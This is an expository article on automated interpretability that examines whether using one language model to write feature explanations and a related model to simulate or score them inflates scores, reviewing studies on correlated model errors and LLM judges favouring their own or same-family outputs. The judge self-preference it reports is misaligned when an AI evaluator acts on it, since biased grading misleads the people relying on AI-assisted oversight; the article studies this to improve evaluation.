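# Using One Language Model Both to Explain and to Simulate a Feature: Shared Blind Spots and Inflated Scores

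## How a feature explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary English, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. It is useful mainly because models have too many of these parts for people to describe by hand. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 of them. A language model writes each description, and a language model also grades it by predicting the part's behaviour from the description. Often the same model does both, and then a good grade may partly reflect how well that model interprets its own phrasing.

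### Neurons, features and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer of the subject model, the model under study, includes a block of simple units called neurons. Every neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each. A neuron whose activation rose sharply on the names of rivers and stayed near zero on everything else would be easy to describe as "names of rivers".

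Most neurons are not like that. They are polysemantic, meaning that they become active in several kinds of text that have little to do with one another, and a short description of such a neuron will leave something out. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular way round this. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each entry in the longer list has a single meaning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the basic form as

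$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ holds the subject model's activations at one token, $h$ is the longer list, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ from $h$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$ small. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. The SAE in *DECODE* (2026), a study of where automated interpretation goes wrong, turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384. Each entry of $h$ is one feature. For explanation, a neuron and an SAE feature are the same kind of object because each yields one number per token, so the word "feature" can refer to both.

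### Writing the description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work copies. The team, at OpenAI, ran text through GPT-2 XL, the subject model, and recorded how active each neuron was on each token. The text consisted of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which modifies the method. For each neuron, the team gave GPT-4, the explainer, the excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Lee and colleagues put the number of these excerpts at five, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, puts it at twenty.

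GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It had no information about the weights that produce the neuron's behaviour or about the neuron's effect on the subject model's output, so the description summarises a correlation. OpenAI made the same point when it announced the work, and warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do badly on text unlike the text it was based on.

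Later pipelines keep the same basic idea and mostly change the prompt. Lee and colleagues found the interleaved numbers wasteful and hard to follow. Their simplest alternative shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the explainer and give it forty 32-token examples with the active tokens emphasised. They sample from a wide range of activation strengths. They found that descriptions built from only the strongest examples tend to be concise and right about those examples but miss the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling evenly from every tenth of the range can instead give descriptions too broad to be useful.

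Explanations are very short, whatever the prompt. The default instruction in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect scores, is to answer in one or two sentences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows one. The explainer has to fit everything it found in its examples into that space, and the reader has to fill in what the explanation leaves open. For example, a description in Paulo and colleagues' paper begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention return and reversal. Two competent readers could disagree about whether this covers "retreat" or the noun "regression", and they would then make different predictions of the feature's activity from the same description.

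### Simulating the feature

In the scoring step, a second model, the simulator, receives the description and some text that was not in the explainer's prompt. It predicts how active the feature is on each token, on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. In the original method, the prediction is an average of those eleven numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each. This limits which models can be used as the simulator, because the method needs an interface that returns token probabilities, and companies do not always offer one.

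The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$, taken over all the tokens $t$ of the test text:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the two averages. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall together along a perfect straight line. At 0 there is no linear relation between them, so the predictions are no help in that sense, and a negative score means that the simulator tends to predict high values where the real ones are low. The formula ignores scale. A simulator that predicts exactly half the true value on every token still scores 1, which is why a prediction out of 10 can stand against an activation measured in other units.

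The choice of test text affects the score considerably. Bills and colleagues used two versions of the test, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) restates. One uses five random excerpts, and the other uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Most features are inactive most of the time, so five random excerpts may contain hardly any activity to predict. Adding top-activating excerpts makes scores steadier but biases them towards the feature's strongest and often most obvious behaviour.

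This tilt can give a high score to a description that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test consists of ten excerpts of 64 tokens, the feature is active once in each of the five top excerpts, and one of the random excerpts mentions a bus stop. A simulator given the description "the word stop" would mark six tokens, five of them correctly. If every value is either 0 or 10, the correlation is 0.91. In ordinary text, the same description could be wrong most of the time. EleutherAI objects that simulation leans towards recall (catching every token on which the feature is active) at the expense of precision (marking only those tokens).

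Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding measure, called ablation scoring. They replace a neuron's real activations inside the subject model with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's output shifts, compared with the shift from using the neuron's average activation instead. This takes a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

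By that measure, most of the explanations were poor. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, with a score of at least 0.8. It said such a score means that "according to GPT‑4" the explanation captures most of what the neuron does where it is most active. That qualifier is accurate but easily lost when the score is reported in a table.

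### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues also argue that it measures the wrong thing for SAE features. Fewer than 0.01% of the relevant contexts activate a given SAE feature, so a good description mainly distinguishes the active contexts from the inactive ones. A predictor that output only zero or the feature's average non-zero activation would already capture most of the variation. They therefore treat a description as a classifier and ask a language model, the scorer, yes/no questions.

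In detection, the scorer reads the description and a whole passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. These scores are on a different scale from simulation scores, which are correlations. *DECODE*, which uses both tests, gives 0.5 as the score for guessing, so 0.6 on detection is weak, while a simulation score of 0.6 would be far above the average for a GPT-2 XL neuron.

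Detection is the more lenient test, since the scorer doesn't have to identify which token activated the feature. Fuzzing is closest to simulation, and of the new scores in Paulo and colleagues' paper, it correlates best with simulation scores. Using both tests is informative because a description that identifies the right tokens but omits their context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common words. Both tests also take less compute per example than simulation, which lets researchers include weak activations and plenty of inactive text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found stored fuzzing items in which the position of the marks reveals the answer, so the construction of the items matters too.

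Asking for yes/no answers instead of numbers does not remove the problem of using one model in two roles, because a language model still writes the explanation and a language model still has to decide what it covers.

### Who writes and who reads

In Bills and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4 is both explainer and simulator, and the subject model also came from OpenAI. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, likewise uses models from a single developer, Google. Gemini Flash writes descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B and simulates from them. The paper scores 1,000 features in each of 154 SAEs this way. Its simulator works on the same sequences that were in the explainer's prompt, with the true activations hidden. A description therefore only has to fit the text it already summarises, which makes the test easier regardless of which model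 simulates.

*SAEBench* uses GPT-4o-mini both to write feature explanations and to judge them. Karvonen and colleagues say the judge predicts from "the feature description it created", and its accuracy is the interpretability score. They applied their evaluations to more than 200 SAEs, so anyone who uses that score to choose between SAE designs is relying partly on how one small model interprets its own descriptions.

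Some early pipelines used different models to explain and simulate, because of an API limit rather than as a precaution. Cunningham and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that helped to establish SAEs for language models, had GPT-4 explain and GPT-3.5 simulate. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, follow the same protocol and explain that, of the two models, only GPT-3.5 had an API that returned token probabilities. Lee and colleagues had the same problem and used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to simulate from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both cases the explainer and simulator came from the same family, so the split would not have removed any habits of phrasing that OpenAI's models share.

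Practice in 2026 is more mixed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the typical pipeline as using the same model to write the description and simulate from it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) merges explanation and scoring into a single prompt. GPT-4o receives a feature's top-activating texts and returns a description, a category and a score. Because GPT-4o sees these texts when it scores, the score does not test whether activations can be predicted from the description alone. It is closer to a rating than to an explanation score in the sense of Bills and colleagues. The paper does compare GPT-4o's annotations with those of human annotators.

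*DECODE* takes descriptions from several explainers, including Llama, and uses Llama to score them all. It acknowledges that using one model for both roles may introduce self-preference bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own output, but argues that classification tasks reduce this risk because they do not ask the model to judge quality. This argument seems right but incomplete. A scorer that must say whether a passage contains the feature has little chance to favour prose it likes, but it can still interpret an ambiguous phrase in the same peculiar way as the explainer, and so answer correctly for a reason that another reader would not share.

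*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and uses Gemini Flash to score both. Using one scorer is sensible if the aim is to isolate the explainer's contribution, but it means that only Gemini Flash scores its own explanations. The paper describes a related problem in its paraphrase test. Gemini Flash both writes and scores the paraphrases, so shared biases could make the scores look more stable than they are.

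*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* most clearly separates the model that writes a description from the model that tests it. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, which come from different developers, each write descriptions and test only the other's. This removes self-agreement from the scores, but it cannot be used to measure how large self-agreement would have been, since neither model tests its own descriptions.

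The explainer can also overlap with the subject model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) builds its explainers from the instruction-tuned versions of the models under study, so a version of Gemma 2 9B describes the features of Gemma 2 9B. It does this because the two versions have internal vectors of the same length, which lets the explainer take in an SAE feature directly. Public collections are harder to classify, because explanations downloaded in bulk may come from several explainer models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their explanations, has a GPT-2 Small page with an old description by GPT-4-turbo, no score, and an option to generate a new description with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page, which documents its version of the OpenAI method, lists recent explanations by both GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

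Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation might predict a neuron well in some way that people could not follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This is reassuring about the ranking of explanations, but it leaves open how much any one score is inflated. An explanation could be better than its rivals and still score higher because the model simulating the neuron shares the habits of the model that wrote the explanation. If GPT-4 scores 0.8 using an explanation written by GPT-4, and an equally able model from another developer would score 0.6 using the same explanation, it is unclear which score measures the quality of the explanation.

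## When a shared blind spot can raise a score, and when it cannot

It is plausible that an explainer sometimes misses a distinction that governs when a feature is active, and that a simulator from the same family, having had much the same training, tends to miss it too. Researchers have measured something close to the second claim. It does not follow that the faulty description will score higher than it deserves, as the case against using related models to write and test descriptions holds, because the score does not depend on the simulator accepting the description.

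An explanation deserves the score that a competent reader with no connection to the explainer would get by using it on text that fairly represents where the feature could be active. A score above that is inflated, and the inflation can come from the reader, the text, or both.

### The check against real activity

Neither the explainer nor the simulator can alter the activations that the subject model produced. If both are wrong about the feature, the predictions are wrong and the score falls. For a given description and test text, the choice of simulator affects the score only through the predictions, so a simulator from the explainer's model family scores higher than one from another family only when its predictions track the real activations better.

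EleutherAI's "stop" feature, for example, is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text has 100 tokens, including ten instances of "stop" after a negation and ten of plain "stop", as in "bus stop". The feature is active only on the first ten. The explainer misses the negation and writes "the word stop". The simulator misses it too, and predicts 10 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else.

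When predictions and activations each take only two values, the Pearson correlation depends on four counts. The simulator marks 10 tokens correctly and 10 wrongly, misses no active tokens, and rightly leaves 80 alone:

$$r=\frac{10\times 80-10\times 0}{\sqrt{20\times 80\times 10\times 90}}\approx 0.67$$

The denominator multiplies the numbers of marked, unmarked, active and inactive tokens. An outside simulator that took the description literally would also get 0.67, so sharing the explainer's mistake did not raise the related simulator's score.

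*DECODE* argues similarly that classification tasks guard against self-preference. This argument answers the simple form of the worry, that two copies of a model will accept each other's mistakes, but it assumes that the test is good.

### Test texts that miss the difference

If we replace the ten plain "stop" tokens with other words, the description "the word stop" leads the simulator to mark ten tokens, all of them active, and the score is 1.00, even though the description is as wrong as it was before.

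Such a text is easy to produce by accident. The five random excerpts in Bills and colleagues' test come to only 320 tokens. If plain "stop" made up one token in 5,000, those excerpts would contain at least one in only about 6% of tests. In most of the others, nothing would count against the wrong description. More generally, with $a$ active tokens, $b$ plain "stop" tokens and $N$ tokens in all,

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{a\,(N-a-b)}{(a+b)(N-a)}}$$

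which is close to $\sqrt{a/(a+b)}$ when the text is long. If ordinary text contained nine plain "stop" tokens for every negated one, the description would score about 0.32 there. Yes/no tests have the same weakness. In a detection test with ten active and ten inactive passages, "the word stop" gets every answer right if no inactive passage contains the word. If all of them do, the scorer answers yes to everything and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

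Explainers do make this mistake. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. They also devised neuron puzzles, in which the right answer is known in advance. The answer to one puzzle is language about stopping, but only when negated. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4 with the original prompt described it as "verbs related to cessation or stopping" and got 0 out of 3. With their plainer prompt, GPT-4 mentioned the negation and got 3 out of 3. So GPT-4 could recognize the distinction, but whether it did depended on how the evidence was laid out.

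Overly broad descriptions are also a known problem for SAE features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for sentences that do not activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, because these better expose false descriptions. Plain "stop" is one such example for the "stop" feature.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a detection score depends only on the description and on where the feature is active, so it cannot show that the description picks out one feature from all the others in the SAE. The formal result covers only features that are active in exactly the same places, which the paper acknowledges is a narrow case, but in practice the problem also affects features that are active in different places. For example, one feature might be active on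 "stop" after "don't" and another on "stop" after "won't". The description "negated stop" would score 1.00 for both if neither feature's test included the other feature's contexts.

None of this depends on model family. With the explanation "the word stop", a simulator from any developer would score 1.00 on a text that has no plain "stop" in it, so changing the text would expose the fault but changing the simulator would not. Model family starts to matter if a language model also writes the test texts. If asked for near misses to "the word stop", a model that had overlooked the negation would probably offer "halt" and "pause" rather than plain "stop", because it would treat plain "stop" as a case where the feature is active.

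### Wording that depends on the reader

The harder text, with its ten plain "stop" tokens, can also be scored using the description "stop commands". A simulator from the explainer's family reads this as "stop" in orders or promises not to stop, so it marks the ten negated tokens and scores 1.00. An outside reader takes the phrase to cover any "stop", marks all twenty, and scores 0.67. The description, text and activations are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.33 comes entirely from how the reader interprets the description.

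Scoring against measured activations does not prevent an inflated score here, because the related simulator's predictions are correct. The explainer also detected the negation. Its error was choosing a phrase that does not convey the negation to most readers, and a simulator that interprets the phrase as intended cannot reveal that error. The score fairly measures how well the two models communicate, but it is too high as a measure of the description, since a person who searched a feature library for "stop commands" would expect something else.

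This kind of inflation occurs only when the explainer finds the real pattern but words it badly, and the simulator still recovers the pattern from the bad wording. A shared misreading that led the simulator to a different pattern would lower the score. For instance, if both models took "stop commands" to mean traffic signals, the simulator would mark the wrong tokens. Training an explainer against a single simulator could make such inflation more common, because the explainer could learn to use loose wording that this simulator interprets correctly but other readers would not.

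Two simulators can also score differently because one is better at the task. A capable model unrelated to the explainer might work out what "stop commands" was meant to cover when a weaker model related to the explainer does not. Separating the effect of relatedness from that of skill requires a balanced comparison of matched and mismatched explainer-simulator pairs.

Rewording the description is an easier check. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* paraphrases each explanation three times and tests every version with the scorer on the same held-out text. If the scores vary a lot, the scorer is responding to wording more than to meaning. Stable scores are harder to interpret, because a paraphrase can fix a flaw in the description. A related model might paraphrase "stop commands" as "orders not to stop", which any reader would understand. The stable score would then be little evidence that the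 original phrase was clear.

### When a model's opinion replaces the measurement

Some evaluations skip the comparison with measured activity and ask a language model whether the description fits the feature's strongest examples. The single prompt in *ScopeSAE* is close to this. A judge that sees ten passages containing "don't stop" and the description "the word stop" will find the word in every passage. If it overlooks the negation, it will give the description full marks, and the examples include no plain "stop" to show that the description is wrong. The original argument holds as stated here, because the judge's approval determines the score. The judge's model family also matters, since a judge from another family might notice the negation and give a lower score.

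The same thing happens, less visibly, when a language model decides which texts contain a concept and an evaluation treats those decisions as the truth about the feature. Relying on agreement among several models is a milder case. *DECODE* treats explainers like human coders in qualitative research and counts agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Since shared biases could also produce agreement, it adds several interpretability metrics as a further check. It also reports that different explainers often contradict one another about the same feature, which is some evidence that their habits differ.

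### Real features that score badly

Shared limits can also lower a score. Suppose the explainer understands the "stop" feature and writes "refusals to stop". The simulator reasonably puts its high predictions on "don't" and "won't", since those words express the refusal, but the feature is active on the token after each of them. All ten high predictions fall on inactive tokens, and the score is −0.11. "The word stop" is a worse description but scores 0.67 on the same text. A detection test would not penalize the misplaced predictions.

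Sometimes neither model can name a feature. When OpenAI announced its method, Bills and colleagues reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, and they raised the possibility that some neurons represent single concepts that people have no words for. The explainer's description of such a feature will be vague, the simulator will predict badly from it, and a researcher who filters by score will discard the feature as noise. If the researcher is comparing SAE designs, the score will favour designs whose features this particular family of models can easily name.

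A low score therefore has at least two possible causes, and *DECODE* tries to separate them. Its category "noisy activation" is for features whose active examples have no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the SAE. "Missed syntax" and "missed context" are for features with a pattern that the descriptions leave out. People have to tell these cases apart by looking at the examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* likewise argues that the usual method confuses the quality of an explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and it proposes tests that need no explanation.

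Sometimes the prompt causes the bad explanation. In another puzzle that Lee and colleagues report, a neuron responds only to historically inaccurate years. With the original prompt, GPT-4 described it as specific years in historical events and got 0 out of 3. That description would score badly on a text full of correct dates, which would make the neuron look incoherent. With the plainer prompt, GPT-4 wrote "incorrect historical dates" and got 3 out of 3. A low score from one explainer with one prompt is therefore weak evidence against a feature.

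### How often models make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that language models share errors. The largest direct test is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark collection. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are usually right.

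On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the HuggingFace questions, which mostly have ten options, they agreed on 42%, against 13% by chance. Two Llama models agreed 97% of the time, and the obvious reason is that one was built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

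A regression then estimated how each factor related to agreement between models. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 0.066 on the HuggingFace data and by 0.022 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could identify only for the HuggingFace models, added another 0.076. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy went with about 0.055 more agreement, more than twice the effect of a shared company. Model family therefore has an effect, but most of the agreement above chance on Helm also appears between models from different companies.

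Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In some cases the inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Both effects have counterparts in feature explanation, where a shared mistake can be approved and a good feature can score badly.

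Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a statistic called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracy. Zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance. The team had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions as multiple choice, to measure similarity, and again in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

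Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, each judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, at 41% to the Llama model's 51%. Goel and colleagues say they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to its judge without also making it less capable.

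### Judges that prefer their own text

Other studies test whether models favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises an early finding that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can recognise their own output to some extent, and that models that do this better have a stronger preference for it. However, a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

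Tasks with known answers make it possible to check whether a judge is wrong to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) counts a preference as harmful only when the judge favours its own objectively wrong answer. Such preferences persist mainly on items that the judge handles badly, as a blind spot would produce. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduces them.

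Other work suggests that early studies exaggerated the effect. An unsure judge will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by accident. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimates how often this happens from comparisons that include none of the judge's own answers. Across reproductions of four well-known papers, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

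*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, also found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names changed this bias by only about eight per cent, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Anonymising descriptions would therefore give little protection where a judge rates them directly.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a family effect separate from a preference for one's own text. The study used models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers; those from its family came from a different model. When the researchers compared judges on the same candidate family, they found that candidates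 received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When the team held the candidate fixed, Yi and Qwen had the same advantage, 7.6 points. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, but the family effect remained after the team averaged over both orders and controlled for human ratings of quality.

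Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each judge found the text. Answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable per token as answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the family coefficient by 61%, although the team does not claim that predictability causes the preference.

These results apply most directly to evaluations in which a model gives its opinion of a description. They apply less to simulation, where a preference for the prose would not obviously improve the predictions. Still, the finding on predictability suggests that a model that assigns twice the probability to a related model's phrasing might also be more likely to interpret "stop commands" the way the related model used it. Neither Awuni and colleagues nor the studies of shared errors tested this.

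### Errors that cross family lines

If models shared errors only within families, an outside simulator would be a clean control. Recent work suggests that it is not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

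$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs all crossed family lines, with Claude and Gemini at the top. The panel contained only two same-family pairs, so the estimate of 0.047 is rough. On a second task, which asked the models to choose the better of two responses, the difference was 0.109.

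The pattern holds for newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was higher, at 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91–93% of the time, so part of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate judges all appear to fail on the same items. However, the correlation was 0.60 on a safety dataset where they were right only 71% of the time.

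Among the smaller open models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were not consistently more correlated within a family than between families. The within-family correlation was 0.078 lower on one dataset and 0.19 higher on another. However, the main group has only one model per family, each tested with two prompt formats, so "within a family" here means one model answering in two formats. This is a poor substitute for comparing two separately trained models from the same family.

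Shared errors also limit what a majority vote can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

A comparison between families can therefore underestimate inflation in the scores of feature explanations. Suppose half of outside models also read "stop commands" as negated "stop". Mismatched pairs would then average about 0.83, and the related simulator's measured advantage would be 0.17. A person who took the phrase literally would still score 0.67, so the real inflation would be 0.33. If every outside model shared the reading, the measured advantage would be zero, but the inflation would still be 0.33.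 A small gap between families is good evidence that the choice of family has little effect on the score, but much weaker evidence that the description is clear.

Using a less similar model as the simulator is an imperfect remedy. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the least similar pairs combined a frontier model with a small open one, and their errors correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, at 66% compared with 89% for the frontier group. A low score from such a simulator could mean that the description depends on a private reading, or that the simulator is bad at the task.

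## Experiments that change the explainer or the scorer

Several research groups have given the same features to two explainers, or the same explanations to two scorers. They mostly had other questions in mind than model families, and each comparison kept one of the two roles fixed. This limits what the results can show. Suppose, as a simplification, that a score is the sum of a constant, the quality $q$ of the explainer's descriptions, the skill $k$ of the scorer, and a bonus $f$ that applies only when both models come from one family. Write $S_{A,B}$ for the score when model A explains and model B scores. If A scores its own descriptions and B's, the difference is

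$$S_{A,A}-S_{B,A}=(q_A-q_B)+f$$

If A and B both score A's descriptions, it is

$$S_{A,A}-S_{A,B}=(k_A-k_B)+f$$

Either experiment yields one number that depends on two unknowns, the family bonus and the skill of the explainer or scorer. A difference of zero could mean that there is no family bonus, or that the bonus makes up for a weaker explainer or a less skilled scorer.

### Two explainers with one scorer

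*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* comes closest to a direct comparison of explainers. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each described the same features from the ten texts that most strongly activated them, and Gemini Flash scored both sets. The features came from SAEs on two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the study measured purity, which is high when the texts that activate a feature most are also the ones that the scorer judges to express the described concept. The average scores were:

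| Subject model | Explainer | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Gemini Flash | 0.740 | 0.643 | 0.555 | 0.621 |
| Pythia-160M | GPT-4o-mini | 0.753 | 0.637 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemini Flash | 0.672 | 0.617 | 0.520 | 0.564 |
| Apertus-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 0.589 |

Gemini Flash gave its own descriptions the higher average score in three of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.006. It scored GPT-4o-mini's descriptions higher in the other five, by up to 0.037. These results show no same-family advantage, but a difference in description quality could mask one. For example, if an unbiased simulator would score GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of Pythia features 0.05 higher than Gemini's, the measured gap of 0.013 would imply a bonus of 0.037 for Gemini. The paper describes the two models as broadly comparable in general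 capability, which makes a large difference in quality less likely, but they could still differ at this task.

Length is another possible confounder, because GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer descriptions. The researchers ran a second version that limited descriptions to ten words. The limit lowered simulation scores for both explainers on Apertus-8B and barely changed them on Pythia-160M. So length seems to matter for Apertus-8B, where GPT-4o-mini also had its larger lead.

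The paper is inconsistent about which model did the scoring. Its main text, its account of the explainer comparison and its list of scoring prompts all name Gemini Flash, but one appendix passage refers to a "fixed, but different model". If a third model did the scoring, neither explainer scored its own work, and the comparison has no bearing on self-agreement. Gemini Flash is more likely the scorer, since three passages name it.

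The simulation test has a similar problem. The paper defines it as a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints is for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, their test was easier than that of Bills and colleagues, which may partly explain why the averages are so much higher than those for GPT-2 XL neurons. Scoring whole texts also gives two readers fewer chances to disagree about which tokens a phrase covers.

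Similar averages can hide large differences on individual features. To measure these, the study uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature got the same score whichever model explained it, and the paper treats anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection had the highest ICCs, at 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B. On the same two models, simulation had 0.57 and 0.44, purity 0.48 and 0.29, and fuzzing 0.30 and 0.13. The confidence intervals for fuzzing include zero.

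The choice of explainer also changes which features score highest. The paper reports the overlap between the two explainers' top-ten lists as a multiple of chance, which for Pythia-160M works out to four shared features for simulation and only one for detection. The detection scores printed in the paper's examples are all multiples of 0.05 between 0.50 and 0.65, so many features must tie and the top ten is partly arbitrary. This could explain the low overlap despite detection's high ICC. The simulation result is harder to dismiss. A family bonus could raise only some features' scores, which would barely show in averages over 250 features.

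### The choice of examples matters more

The same study also ran its procedure five times with Gemini Flash in both roles, changing only the examples. Each run drew ten texts at random from each feature's 100 most activating texts and produced a new description and score. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores for the five runs were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124, a range of 0.646, which is about fifty times the difference between the two explainers. The paper's variance table attributes 50% of the variation in these scores to the choice of examples (the main text gives 59%) and 5% to the explainer.

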